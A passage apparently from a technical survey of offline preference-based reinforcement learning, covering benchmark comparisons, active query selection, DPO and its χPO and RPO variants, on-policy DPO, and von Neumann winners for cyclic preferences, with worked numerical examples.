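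A script labelled these comparisons, not people. It marked the segment with the higher true reward as preferred if the difference was more than 12.5, and otherwise recorded a tie. Unlike the judge in the theorems, the script never makes a mistake. Wang and Zhou mention real human feedback in their introduction, but explain in an appendix that they used the true reward.

The table shows success rates in per cent with 1,000 labels, plus or minus one standard deviation across runs. IQL has no guarantee for this setting. It learns from a reward model fitted to the comparisons, except in the first column, where it uses the true rewards. MCP's results are averaged over three runs, and the others over five.

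| Task | IQL, true rewards | IQL | APPO | PVO | MCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close box | 93 ± 3 | 41 ± 22 | 34 ± 18 | 59 ± 17 | 11 ± 6 |
| Turn dial | 75 ± 5 | 77 ± 11 | 81 ± 7 | 84 ± 5 | 48 ± 6 |
| Open drawer | 100 ± 0 | 100 ± 1 | 99 ± 3 | 100 ± 0 | 99 ± 0 |
| Pull lever | 98 ± 2 | 87 ± 6 | 77 ± 4 | 97 ± 3 | 83 ± 6 |
| Sweep into hole | 79 ± 8 | 24 ± 6 | 18 ± 11 | 28 ± 4 | 34 ± 3 |
| Sweep | 98 ± 2 | 99 ± 1 | 17 ± 12 | 94 ± 6 | 21 ± 12 |
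| Press button | 88 ± 5 | 20 ± 5 | 59 ± 19 | 43 ± 19 | 63 ± 18 |
| Press button behind wall | 56 ± 6 | 22 ± 5 | 63 ± 18 | 48 ± 15 | 70 ± 15 |
| Average | 86 | 59 | 56 | 69 | 54 |

PVO has the highest average among the methods that learn from comparisons, but no method is best on every task. APPO and MCP, which solve similar games, both do well on button pressing and badly on sweeping. PVO's results look more like those of IQL, on which its code is based. Many of the differences between methods are smaller than the spread between runs of the same method.

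Increasing the number of labels from 500 to 1,000 raised the average by only about five points for IQL, three for PVO and two for APPO.

Rankings also depend on how carefully researchers tune the baselines. In the APPO experiments, IQL with a learned reward averaged 50% over both label counts, compared with 55% for APPO. In the PVO experiments, Kang and Oh searched over one of IQL's settings, and IQL reached 56%, slightly ahead of APPO. Three other methods without guarantees averaged between 15% and 40%. Wang and Zhou conclude that MCP performs best because it has the best average rank across tasks, but its mean success rate over both label counts is 51%, below APPO's.

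APPO did much worse on a second collection of Meta-World data, which mixes expert, random and off-task trajectories. It averaged 24%, against 63% for IQL and 71% for PVO. APPO's theorem requires the data to cover only the optimal policy, so one might have expected the expert trajectories to help. On three simulated walking and running tasks, PVO had an average return of 509, IQL 484 and APPO 337.

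The value alignment loss itself seems to help. PVO and IQL share networks and most of their training procedure, and replacing the usual loss with value alignment also improved two other offline algorithms. The penalties in MCP also matter, because the learner made little progress on the lever task without either one.

Wang and Zhou also tested a simulated humanoid and a simulated four-legged robot, which have many more joints. On the humanoid, MCP had an average return of 1,731, compared with 1,586 for IQL and 1,365 for APPO, and it led by a similar margin on the four-legged robot. On one graphics card, 100,000 training steps took only 23 minutes for IQL, 34 for MCP and 37 for APPO.

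### Choosing which comparisons to buy

The methods so far learn from a fixed set of comparisons. Often, though, a designer has plenty of recorded trajectories but no preference labels, and can pay a judge for a limited number of comparisons. The agent still can't act in the environment, but it can choose which trajectories the judge compares.

The simplest approach is to pick pairs of recorded trajectories, either at random or where several reward models disagree about the answer. Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, propose asking about simulated trajectories instead. Their algorithm, Sim-OPRL, first trains several models of the dynamics on the recorded data, then repeats four steps:

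1. It fits several reward models to the answers so far.
2. For each reward model, it finds the best policy in the simulated environment, subtracting a penalty wherever the dynamics models disagree.
3. It runs these policies in the simulation and picks the two trajectories whose comparison the reward models disagree about most.
4. It asks the judge to compare them.

The agent is pessimistic about dynamics because it can't collect more data about them, and optimistic about rewards because the judge can correct its mistakes. Each candidate policy is the best one under some plausible reward function, so the agent asks about behaviour that might be optimal. The final policy is pessimistic about both rewards and dynamics, and maximises the estimated reward minus penalties for uncertainty about each.

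In theory, this removes the reward coverage coefficient C_r from the bound. For example, every recorded trajectory in the earlier dataset ended in one a₁ and one a₂. An agent with a simulator could get informative answers by asking the judge to compare a₁, a₁ with a₂, a₂.

Coverage still matters for the dynamics. Errors in the dynamics model would leave a loss of ε_T even with the true rewards, so reaching a loss of ε takes a number of labels proportional to 1/(ε − ε_T)². To reach a loss of 0.1, a model with ε_T = 0.05 needs four times as many labels as a perfect one.

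Like FREEHAND, the exact algorithm uses confidence sets. The code instead estimates uncertainty from how much the trained models disagree, and this estimate may be too low if all the models make the same mistake.

Pace and colleagues counted how many labels each method needed to come within 20 points of the optimal return on a 0-to-100 scale. The table gives averages over six runs, with 95% confidence intervals. The online method in the last column can run its policies in the real environment.

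| Environment | Recorded pairs with most disagreement | Sim-OPRL | Online method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small example with few states | 30 ± 4 | 4 ± 2 | 4 ± 2 |
| Grid world | 66 ± 7 | 49 ± 7 | 32 ± 4 |
| Four-room maze | 53 ± 5 | 41 ± 5 | 25 ± 3 |
| Running robot, random data | 71 ± 8 | 50 ± 10 | 36 ± 3 |
| Treatment of simulated sepsis patients | 642 ± 72 | 225 ± 46 | 75 ± 11 |

Asking about simulated trajectories took between about a quarter and almost 90% fewer labels than asking about recorded pairs. In the small example, performance dropped when Pace and colleagues removed pessimism about the dynamics from either the choice of questions or the final policy. Simulated trajectories are also useful in medicine, where a hospital may not want to show real patient records to outside experts. But the judge has to assess events that never happened, and if the simulator is wrong, those events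 may be impossible.

OPRIDE, an algorithm by Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), asks only about recorded trajectories but chooses them differently. It trains several reward models on resampled data and a value function for each. It then picks the trajectories A and B, and the value functions V₁ and V₂, with the largest value of

|(V₁(A) − V₂(A)) − (V₁(B) − V₂(B))|.

If V₁ and V₂ give A values of 8 and 5 but give B the same value, this quantity is 3, and the judge's answer would help show which is right. If V₁ is 3 higher than V₂ on both trajectories, the quantity is zero, because comparisons can't reveal the overall level. Yang and colleagues use values instead of rewards because reward models may differ on situations that a good policy would never enter, and resolving those differences wastes labels.

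Once it has the answers, OPRIDE adds pessimism through the discount factor, which sets how much future reward counts. It lowers the factor for the recorded actions whose estimated values vary most between models. For example, if the next state has a value of 10, reducing the factor from 0.99 to 0.9 lowers that state's contribution from 9.9 to 9. This is pessimistic only if future values are positive, as they are when rewards lie between 0 and 1. With negative rewards, lowering the factor would make uncertain actions look better.

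Yang and colleagues report strong performance on Meta-World with as few as ten comparisons. Their theoretical analysis covers a different procedure, in which the agent builds a confidence set of return functions, finds the policies that could be optimal, and compares the two policies these functions disagree about most. This procedure is closer to Sim-OPRL than to the code. The code can use only recorded trajectories, so it would still learn nothing from the a₁, a₂ dataset.

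## Guarantees for fine-tuning language models on fixed preference data

As a safeguard, developers who fine-tune language models on comparisons usually penalize moving the model away from a reference model, normally the model before preference training. They rarely compute a worst plausible reward. Zhu and colleagues suggested that the penalty serves a similar purpose to pessimism. It does so only partly, and several newer algorithms try to correct this with small changes to the training loss.

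### The penalised objective and its solution

Given a prompt x, the policy π produces a complete reply a with probability π(a|x). Training maximises

J_β(π) = E[r(x, a)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π_ref is the reference model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of ln(π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) over replies drawn from π, and β sets how much each unit of divergence costs.

The best policy for this objective has a simple form:

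π_β(a|x) = π_ref(a|x) · exp(r(x, a)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x, a) = β ln(π_β(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) + β ln Z(x).

Substituting this into the objective gives, for each prompt,

J_β(π) = β ln Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_β).

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π_β.

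Suppose the reference model gives three replies with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the best policy gives them with probabilities of 28%, 38% and 34%. With β = 0.1, the best policy gives the third reply more than 99.9% of the time.

### Direct preference optimisation

In the InstructGPT pipeline, developers first fit a reward model and then search for π_β by reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the two steps. The formula for r(x, a) expresses the reward through the policy, and its unknown term β ln Z(x) is the same for both replies to a prompt, so it cancels from the reward gap. The Bradley–Terry likelihood then depends only on the policy. For each record, with preferred reply a⁺ and rejected reply a⁻, the DPO loss is

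−ln σ( β ln(π(a⁺|x)/π_ref(a⁺|x)) − β ln(π(a⁻|x)/π_ref(a⁻|x)) ).

This is maximum likelihood again, with β ln(π/π_ref) as an implicit reward. It requires no separate reward model and no sampling of replies during training.

With β = 0.1, a model that makes the preferred reply ten times as likely as before and the rejected one a tenth as likely has an implicit reward gap of only 0.46, which corresponds to a 61% predicted probability that the judge favors the preferred reply. Raising that probability to 73% requires changing the odds between the two replies by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Fitting the judge's answers can therefore move the model far from the reference.

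### Why the KL penalty is too weak to be pessimism

If the reference model wrote the recorded replies, replies it rarely gives are also rare in the data. Shifting the policy towards them increases the KL divergence, so the penalty discourages the policy from relying on uncertain rewards. But the penalty grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio, so making a reply a million times more likely, rather than a thousand times, only doubles the penalty per unit of probability.

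Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, give an example with one prompt and four replies, where n is the number of comparisons:

| Reply | Probability under π_ref | True reward | False reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| P | just under 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| U | 1/(2n) | 1 | 0 |
| V | 1/(2n) | 0 | 1 |

With probability about 13.5%, neither U nor V appears in any comparison. The true and false reward functions then fit the data equally well, and the learner may pick the false one. It cannot discover that U is best, but it could choose S, which has the same reward under both functions. A pessimistic learner would choose S because U and V each have a worst plausible reward of 0.

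For n = 10,000 and β = 0.05, the policy that maximises the penalised objective under the false reward function chooses V 69% of the time and gets 0.34 less reward than always choosing S. DPO returns the same policy if its policy class corresponds to these two reward functions, so the weakness comes from the KL penalty rather than the lack of a reward model.

Raising β to 0.1 avoids the failure on this prompt, and the policy loses only 0.01. But a larger β increases the loss on other prompts. Suppose a second prompt has two equally common replies whose rewards differ by 0.13, and the learned rewards match this gap exactly. With β = 0.1, the policy still gives the worse reply 21% of the time and loses 0.028.

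β can't fall much below 1/(2 ln n) without risking a loss on the first prompt, and for any β there is some reward gap at which the second kind of loss is about 0.28β. The total loss therefore shrinks only like 1/ln n, so halving it requires squaring the number of comparisons, for instance from 10,000 to 100 million. Huang and colleagues prove with a more elaborate construction that no choice of β lets DPO avoid this trade-off.

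### What DPO needs the data to cover

In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) compare DPO with the two-step method that fits a reward model and then trains the policy on its own samples. They call the second method online because it keeps sampling replies from the current policy, but it collects no new comparisons and fits its reward model to the same fixed dataset that DPO uses.

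Their condition for DPO, global coverage, is a form of all-policy coverage. It requires the ratio π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x) to be at most a constant C_glo for every policy, prompt and reply. Since a policy could always give the reference model's least likely reply, C_glo is at least 1 divided by the probability the reference model gives that reply. If that reply has 100 word fragments, each with a probability of 1%, C_glo is at least 10²⁰⁰.

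Without global coverage, DPO can fail even if its implicit rewards are accurate on the recorded replies. Suppose the reference model gives each of two replies half the time and never gives a third. Both replies have a reward of 0, so the reference model is already optimal. With β = 0.1, a policy whose implicit reward is −0.1 for both gives each of them 18% of the time (½ · e⁻¹) and gives the third reply the remaining 63% of the time.

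The implicit gap between the two recorded replies is correct, so this policy has the same DPO loss as the optimal one. But its KL divergence from the reference is infinite, so J_β is minus infinity. A real language model gives every reply some probability, which makes the divergence finite, but the DPO loss still doesn't prevent probability from moving to replies that nobody compared.

The two-step method avoids this failure if the reward model's outputs stay between −R′ and R′. The trained policy must score at least as well on the penalised objective as the reference model, which incurs no KL penalty. Its reward can exceed the reference model's by at most 2R′, so its KL divergence from the reference model is at most 2R′/β. Coverage then matters only for policies within this KL bound. If ε is the mean squared error of the rewards on replies from π_ref, the shortfall in J_β is of order C ·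 √ε for both methods, where C is C_glo for DPO and the smaller, local coefficient for the two-step method.

The local coefficient can still be huge. With R′ = 1 and β = 0.1, the KL limit is 20, so a policy within the limit can always give a reply that the reference model gives once in 485 million samples. Song and colleagues conjecture that the KL penalty is too weak for a guarantee that depends only on how well the data cover the target policy, and Huang and colleagues' example also suggests this. Jia and colleagues improved the DPO guarantee so that it depends on per-step rather than per-trajectory coverage, but the two are nearly the same for language models.

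### Adding fresh samples without fresh labels

DPO is derived from a KL-penalised objective, but its loss uses only the recorded replies. Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), by Song and colleagues, adds a second KL penalty, which it estimates from replies sampled from the current model. These samples need no labels or reward model.

They tested HyPO on summarising Reddit posts with two small Pythia models, using GPT-4 as the judge. With the 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO had a higher win rate than DPO (51% versus 44%) and a lower KL divergence from the reference model (49 versus 69). Its win rate was still below that of PPO, the algorithm used for InstructGPT. In a chat test with Llama 3 8B, HyPO did better than DPO on both benchmarks, but on one of them it only matched the model's score before this training, while DPO scored below it.

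Song and colleagues also explain why DPO often makes both the preferred and the rejected reply less likely. Lowering both probabilities can be correct. Suppose three replies are equally likely under the reference model, their rewards of 0, 1 and 2 are linear in known features, and the data compare only the first two. A learner that knows the features can infer that the third reply is even better. With β = 1, the probability of the rejected reply falls from 33% to 9% and that of the preferred reply from 33% to 24%, while that of the third rises to 67%.

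The same pattern appears when the inference is wrong. In Huang and colleagues' four-reply example, the probability of S falls from 50% to 31% at β = 0.05, although S is the best reply in the data. We therefore can't tell whether training is going well from a falling probability for preferred replies.

### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Huang and colleagues' algorithm, χPO, makes one main change to DPO. Let z = π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x). Wherever the DPO loss contains ln z, χPO uses

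φ(z) = z + ln z.

It also clips the resulting reward gap to the range that true rewards could produce. For a reply that has become 100 times more likely, ln z is 4.6 and φ(z) is 104.6.

The new function comes from a stronger penalty, which adds the chi-squared divergence to the KL divergence. The chi-squared divergence is half the average of (z − 1)² over replies from the reference model. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one reply to another doesn't change the objective, so the reward minus the marginal penalty is the same for every reply. Apart from constants, the marginal penalty is β ln z from the KL term plus βz from the chi-squared term. The reward is therefore βφ(z) plus a constant that cancels when two replies are compared, as in DPO. The KL term is still needed because the chi-squared penalty alone can push probabilities to exactly zero, where this formula no longer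 holds.

If rewards range from 0 to R, the KL penalty alone allows the best policy to make a reply up to about exp(R/β) times more likely. The combined penalty limits the increase to about 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.05, these limits are 485 million and 21. In the four-reply example, with 10,000 comparisons and the false reward function, the policies do as follows:

| β | Chance of V, KL only | Reward lost against S, KL only | Chance of V, combined | Reward lost against S, combined |
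|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5% | 0.011 | 0.03% | 0.020 |
| 0.05 | 69% | 0.34 | 0.05% | 0.0004 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.24% | 0.001 |

At β = 0.1, the combined penalty does slightly worse because it keeps the policy from moving completely away from P. But it remains safe when β is small. At β = 0.01, the resulting policy also chooses the better reply almost every time on the second prompt, where the gap is 0.13, so one value of β works for both prompts.

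### Why the stronger penalty gives a single-policy guarantee

Huang and colleagues measure coverage by C(π), the average of π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x) over replies drawn from π. C(π) equals 1 plus twice the chi-squared divergence. In the example, C is 2 for the policy that always chooses S and 2n for the policy that always chooses U.

Let e be the root-mean-square error of the estimated reward gaps on recorded pairs. The average error on replies from another policy π is then at most about e · √C(π). Leaving out constants, the proof has three steps:

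1. **The penalty cancels the learned policy's error.** The estimate can be too high for the learned policy π̂ by up to e√C(π̂), but the objective subtracts βC(π̂). The difference is at most e²/(4β), however large C(π̂) is.
2. **The target's value is too low by a limited amount.** For a target policy π_t, the estimation error and the penalty add up to at most e√C(π_t) + βC(π_t).
3. **The best β balances the terms.** The total loss is at most about e√C(π_t) + βC(π_t) + e²/β. Setting β = e/√C(π_t) makes all three terms equal.

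If e = 0.01 and C(π_t) = 4, the best β is 0.005 and the bound is 0.06. The first step fails with a KL penalty, because C(π) is at least exp(KL). At a KL divergence of 20, √C(π) is at least 22,000, while the penalty is only 20β.

Since e shrinks like 1/√n, the loss is of order √(C(π_t)/n). It doesn't depend on how well the data cover other policies, so χPO has the same kind of guarantee as FREEHAND without needing a confidence set. The developer usually doesn't know C(π_t), though, and choosing β without it gives a bound that grows like C(π_t) instead of its square root.

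The guarantee also requires the policy class to contain the best policy for the combined penalty and the implicit rewards to have a limited range. The bound contains a factor of e^(2R), about 22,000 for R = 5, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the Bradley–Terry model.

The largest obstacle is C(π_t) itself. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), which mainly studies preferences that no reward function explains, gives some evidence on coverage in practice. It cites an earlier training run in which the average probability ratio between the trained and initial models exceeded e²⁵, or about 70 billion. It also reports an average KL divergence of 456 between two sizes of Google's Gemma model. If a target policy were that far from the policy that generated the data, C(π_t) would be at least e⁴⁵⁶. The guarantee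 is therefore informative only for targets that stay close to the reference model.

### How χPO performed

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on the same summarisation task, using a one-billion-parameter Pythia model and GPT-4o as the judge. The table shows win rates in per cent, plus or minus one standard error over three runs. An epoch is one pass through the data.

| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
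|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

With standard settings (β = 0.05 and one epoch), the difference between χPO and DPO is within the noise. The advantage of χPO is that it degrades less under bad settings, as the theory predicts. The comparison somewhat favors χPO, because its loss adds a second penalty term to DPO's KL term, so the same β gives χPO a stronger penalty. A developer who tunes β and stops DPO early might lose little by using it instead of χPO, but needs a reliable way to tell when to stop.

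### A supervised loss as the pessimistic term

A different repair adds ordinary imitation to DPO. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, derive it from a game like those in the previous section. The policy maximises, and the reward function r minimises,

L(r) + α · (E_π[r] − E_base[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)).

Here L(r) is the average negative log-likelihood of the judge's answers, α is a weight, and the base distribution of replies plays the role of FREEHAND's reference distribution.

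Solving this game directly would be hard for a language model. Liu and colleagues simplify it in three steps:

1. They swap the order, so that the learner chooses the reward function first and the policy responds. Under certain conditions this doesn't change the solution.
2. For any fixed r, the best policy is the familiar π_r, proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β), and its penalised reward is β ln Z.
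3. They write r in terms of π_r, as in DPO. The β ln Z terms cancel, and the bracket becomes −β times the average of ln(π_r/π_ref) over replies from the base distribution.

The remaining objective is the DPO loss minus αβ times the average log-probability of the base replies. Minimising it fits the policy to the comparisons while also training it to imitate those replies. In practice, the base replies can be the preferred replies in the dataset, which makes the second term the usual supervised fine-tuning loss. Liu and colleagues call the algorithm Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO).

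Their smallest example has three replies, *a*, *b* and *c*, with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and a single comparison, in which *a* beat *b*. The DPO loss reaches its minimum whenever the policy never gives *b*, so a policy that gives *a* and *c* half the time each has the same loss as one that always gives *a*. The imitation term rules out the mixed policy because that term improves as the probability of *a* increases.

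Changing β in DPO doesn't have this effect. On each record, DPO's gradient raises the difference between the log-probabilities of the two replies, and that difference can grow even when both fall. β changes only the size of that gradient, while the imitation term changes its direction.

Liu and colleagues prove a guarantee for the original game that requires the data to cover only the target policy. They also trained two 7-billion-parameter Zephyr chat models with RPO instead of the DPO used for the released versions. RPO did better than DPO on held-out comparisons and on two chat benchmarks, and it lowered the probability of the preferred replies much less.

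Huang and colleagues object to the first step. The swap is valid if the class of reward functions is convex, that is, if it contains every weighted average of its members. They consider convexity unrealistic for neural networks. In their four-reply example, the class contains only the true reward function and the false one. Both give the same policy probabilities for S and P, so imitating S and P doesn't help the learner choose between the two functions. RPO can then return the same bad policy as DPO.

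Adding averages of the two functions fixes the problem. The learner would pick the equal average, which gives U and V rewards of 0.5 each, and at β = 0.05 the resulting policy chooses S more than 99.9% of the time. The counterexample shows that the guarantee needs convexity, but it doesn't show how often RPO fails in practice, because a large network might also be able to represent such averages.

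### Faster rates under a KL penalty

The bounds so far shrink like 1/√n. A faster rate is possible if the goal is to maximise J_β for a fixed β, rather than the reward alone. The derivation of π_β showed that a policy's shortfall in J_β is exactly β · KL(π ‖ π_β). When the error in the rewards is small, this KL divergence grows with the square of that error.

Suppose two replies are equally good and equally common, and β = 0.1. If the learner rates one of them 0.02 higher than the other, it gives that reply 55% of the time and its shortfall is 0.0005. Halving the error quarters the shortfall, to about 0.000125. Reward errors typically shrink like 1/√n, so the shortfall shrinks like 1/n, and halving the shortfall takes twice as much data instead of four times as much.

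This doesn't make it easier to find the policy with the highest reward, because the comparison is with π_β, which loses some reward by staying near the reference. Lowering β reduces this loss but makes the policy more sensitive to reward errors.

The faster rate is still multiplied by a coverage factor. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) prove in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* that, for learners that use only comparisons of the initial model's replies, the KL error on some problems is at least of order C/n once n is large, where C measures how poorly those replies cover π_β. They cite an upper bound of the same order, apart from a factor for the number of features.

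### How sampling from the current policy improves coverage

Kim and colleagues show that collecting new comparisons can remove C from the leading term. They study a simple procedure, on-policy DPO, which repeats three steps:

1. Sample two replies to each prompt from the current model.
2. Have a judge compare them.
3. Minimise the DPO loss on the new comparisons, with the original model still as the reference.

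Unlike HyPO, this method needs a judge in every round. It has no bonus for exploring uncertain replies. The improvement comes from each round moving the model closer to π_β, which makes the next round's replies more like those π_β would give.

For policies with linear features, C(r) is the worst coverage of π_β by any policy whose weights are within distance r of the right ones. It is at most e^(2r), which is about 22,000 at a distance of 5, 150 at 2.5 and 12 at 1.25. The first batch must be large enough to make progress despite poor coverage, but once it has halved the distance, the next batch is far more informative.

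Let R be the initial distance and ε the final error in the weights. Leaving out constants, dimension-dependent factors and most logarithms, an offline learner needs C(R)/ε² comparisons on the hardest problems, while on-policy DPO needs the larger of R²/ε² and C(R) · ln(R/ε). For R = 5:

| Final error ε | Offline | On-policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2 million | 86,000 |
| 0.01 | 220 million | 250,000 |

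Both methods need about C(R) comparisons at the start, because the first replies have to come from the initial model. The result assumes that rewards are bounded and that the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly. If the judge has systematic errors, the policy converges to the judge's preferences.

The analysis also suggests when to collect the most comparisons. The batch size needed to shrink the distance r by a fixed proportion scales as C(r)/r². If C(r) = e^(2r), this ratio is about 880 at a distance of 5, falls to 7 at a distance of 1 and rises again to about 10,000 at 0.01. Early batches must be large because coverage is poor, and late batches must be large because the required precision is high. Batches in between can be small.

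Kim and colleagues also propose a way to remove the dependence on C. Half of each batch comes from the current model, and the other half from a fixed distribution of prompts and replies that they choose to be informative about every feature. Two rounds are then enough, with on the order of dR²/ε² comparisons for d features. However, the designer must know the features and solve a separate optimisation problem for every prompt.

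### Tests of fresh samples

Kim and colleagues tested this on summarisation, training a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters and using a larger reward model as the judge. On-policy DPO kept improving over its five rounds. Ordinary DPO, which made five passes through the first round's comparisons, levelled off and then got worse after the first pass. This fits the theory, but on-policy DPO also received five times as many labelled pairs, so better coverage, more data or both could explain its advantage.

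They also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B for general chat. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that compares a model's replies with those of GPT-4 Turbo, its win rate, corrected for reply length, was 32% before training. Three passes of offline DPO raised this to 41%. On-policy DPO reached 40%, 43% and 45% after its first, second and third rounds. These models are small by current standards, as are those that Song, Huang and Liu and their colleagues trained.

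If no judge is available, a developer can still fit a reward model to the fixed comparisons and use it to score new samples. Kim and colleagues analyse methods that train the policy to match the differences between these scores directly, without first using them to sample random preferences. Because this removes that randomness from the training targets, the error in the policy's implicit rewards can shrink at a rate of 1/n instead of 1/√n.

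The choice of reference model matters when training runs for many rounds. REBEL, an existing multi-round method, penalises distance from the previous round's policy instead of the original model. If every round reaches its optimum, the policy after K rounds is proportional to π_ref · exp(Kr/β), so ten rounds with β = 0.1 have the same effect as one round with β = 0.01. In the chat test, REBEL's win rate peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. A version that subtracts some of the reward the policy has already learned kept improving and reached 44.1%.

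All the new scores in these methods come from the same reward model, so its mistakes don't average out. Kim and colleagues' bound therefore never falls below the reward model's error on replies from the target policy, however many replies the developer samples.

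## Learning policies when preferences form cycles

Nearly all the guarantees for offline learning so far assume that some reward function explains the judge's answers. No reward function can explain them if the preferences form a cycle. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.9, B beats C with probability 0.6, and C beats A with probability 0.7. With an increasing link function, the rewards would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible.

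A learner can still fit rewards to such answers, but which option gets the highest reward depends on which pairs the data contain. With equally many comparisons of each pair, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards are about 0.69 for A, 0.55 for C and 0 for B. The learner then always chooses A, which loses to C 70% of the time. If the data contain no comparisons of A with B, B gets the highest reward, although A beats B 90% of the time. If the data contain no comparisons of B with C, C gets the highest reward.

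*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by training a preference model that takes both replies as input and predicts the winner directly. With enough data, its prediction for one pair doesn't depend on how often the other pairs appear.

### A mixture that no option beats

Each single option in the example loses to some other option at least 60% of the time. But suppose the agent picks at random, choosing A with probability 1/7, B with 2/7 and C with 4/7. Its chances of winning are:

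- against A: 1/7 × 0.5 + 2/7 × 0.1 + 4/7 × 0.7 = 0.5
- against B: 1/7 × 0.9 + 2/7 × 0.5 + 4/7 × 0.4 = 0.5
- against C: 1/7 × 0.3 + 2/7 × 0.6 + 4/7 × 0.5 = 0.5

In a three-option cycle, each option's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two. B beats C by only 0.1, so A gets the smallest weight.

Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, call such a mixture a von Neumann winner. It is a probability distribution w over the options such that, for every option b,

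Σ_a w(a) · P(a beats b) ≥ 1/2.

Another name for it, which *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) also gives, is the maximal lottery.

The term "von Neumann winner" comes from game theory. In the corresponding game, two players each choose an option in secret, and each player's payoff is the probability that the judge prefers their choice, minus 1/2. The game is symmetric, and the payoffs add up to zero. If both players use the von Neumann winner, neither can gain by switching, so this is an equilibrium.

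A von Neumann winner always exists. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, there is a number v such that the first player has a mixture that wins with probability at least v against every strategy, and the second player has a mixture that holds the first player's probability of winning to at most v. The first player can copy the second player's mixture and win with probability 1/2, so v is at least 1/2.

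If one option beats all the others, it is the only von Neumann winner. Adding duplicate options doesn't change the von Neumann winner in substance. In the example, A has the highest Borda score, but adding an identical copy of A gives C the highest score. The von Neumann winner only splits A's probability of 1/7 between the two copies. Dudík and colleagues consider this important because a large class of policies may contain many identical ones.

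### From options to policies

To handle contexts, Dudík and colleagues treat each policy as an option and average its duel results over contexts. The von Neumann winner is then a random mixture of policies that beats or ties every policy in the class. With K options per context and N policies, they can find a mixture that wins at least 1/2 − ε/2 of the time from about K² ln(N/δ)/ε² comparisons of uniformly random pairs. For ten options, a million policies, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 170,000 comparisons, ignoring constants. For a language model, K is the number of possible replies, which makes the bound too large to be useful.

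According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Wang, Liu and Jin were the first to study this goal for policies that produce whole trajectories. Munos and colleagues then applied it to language models as Nash learning from human feedback. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) proposed Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), in which a single policy competes against itself.

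### One self-play update

In each round of SPO, the agent calculates w(a), the probability that option a beats an option drawn from the current policy π. It then updates the policy by

π_new(a) ∝ π(a) · exp(w(a)/η),

where a smaller η means a larger change. Starting from equal probabilities with η = 1, the first update in the example is:

| Option | Probability before | Win rate against current policy | Multiplier | Probability after |
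|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33.3% | 56.7% | 1.76 | 35.5% |
| B | 33.3% | 40.0% | 1.49 | 30.1% |
| C | 33.3% | 53.3% | 1.70 | 34.4% |

A gains most at first because it nearly always beats B. As A becomes more common and B rarer, C gains because it beats A. Then B recovers because it beats C. The policy keeps circling the equilibrium, but its average over all rounds approaches the von Neumann winner. Swamy and colleagues' bound for this procedure guarantees that, with three options, the average policy wins at least 49% of the time against any opponent after about 176,000 updates.

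Sparring, the dueling bandit method described earlier, uses two learners. One is enough here because two copies that start with the same policy and follow the same rule would receive the same win rates in every round and stay identical.

For robots, the agent gives each new trajectory a reward equal to its average result against the last 10 to 100 trajectories and passes it to a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on three options with simulated groups of judges whose pooled preferences formed a cycle. SPO found the von Neumann winner almost exactly, while a learner with a reward model typically ended up choosing only one option. On simulated robots with a true reward function, SPO did as well as or better than the learner with a reward model. When some answers were wrong, SPO did noticeably worse on some tasks, probably because it had no learned model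 to average out the errors.

An average over rounds is inconvenient for language models, because the developer would have to store every past policy. Munos and colleagues make the last policy converge by adding KL penalties to the game. The first player's payoff becomes

P(π beats π′) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref).

This game has exactly one equilibrium. The Nash-MD algorithm blends the current policy with the reference model, then applies the self-play update to the blend, using the blend as the opponent too. After T updates, the KL divergence from the equilibrium is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)). With β = 0.1, about 80,000 updates bring it below 0.01.

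The penalty moves the equilibrium away from the von Neumann winner. In the example, with β = 0.1 and a uniform reference model, the agent chooses A 28%, B 20% and C 52% of the time. Always choosing C beats this policy 54% of the time.

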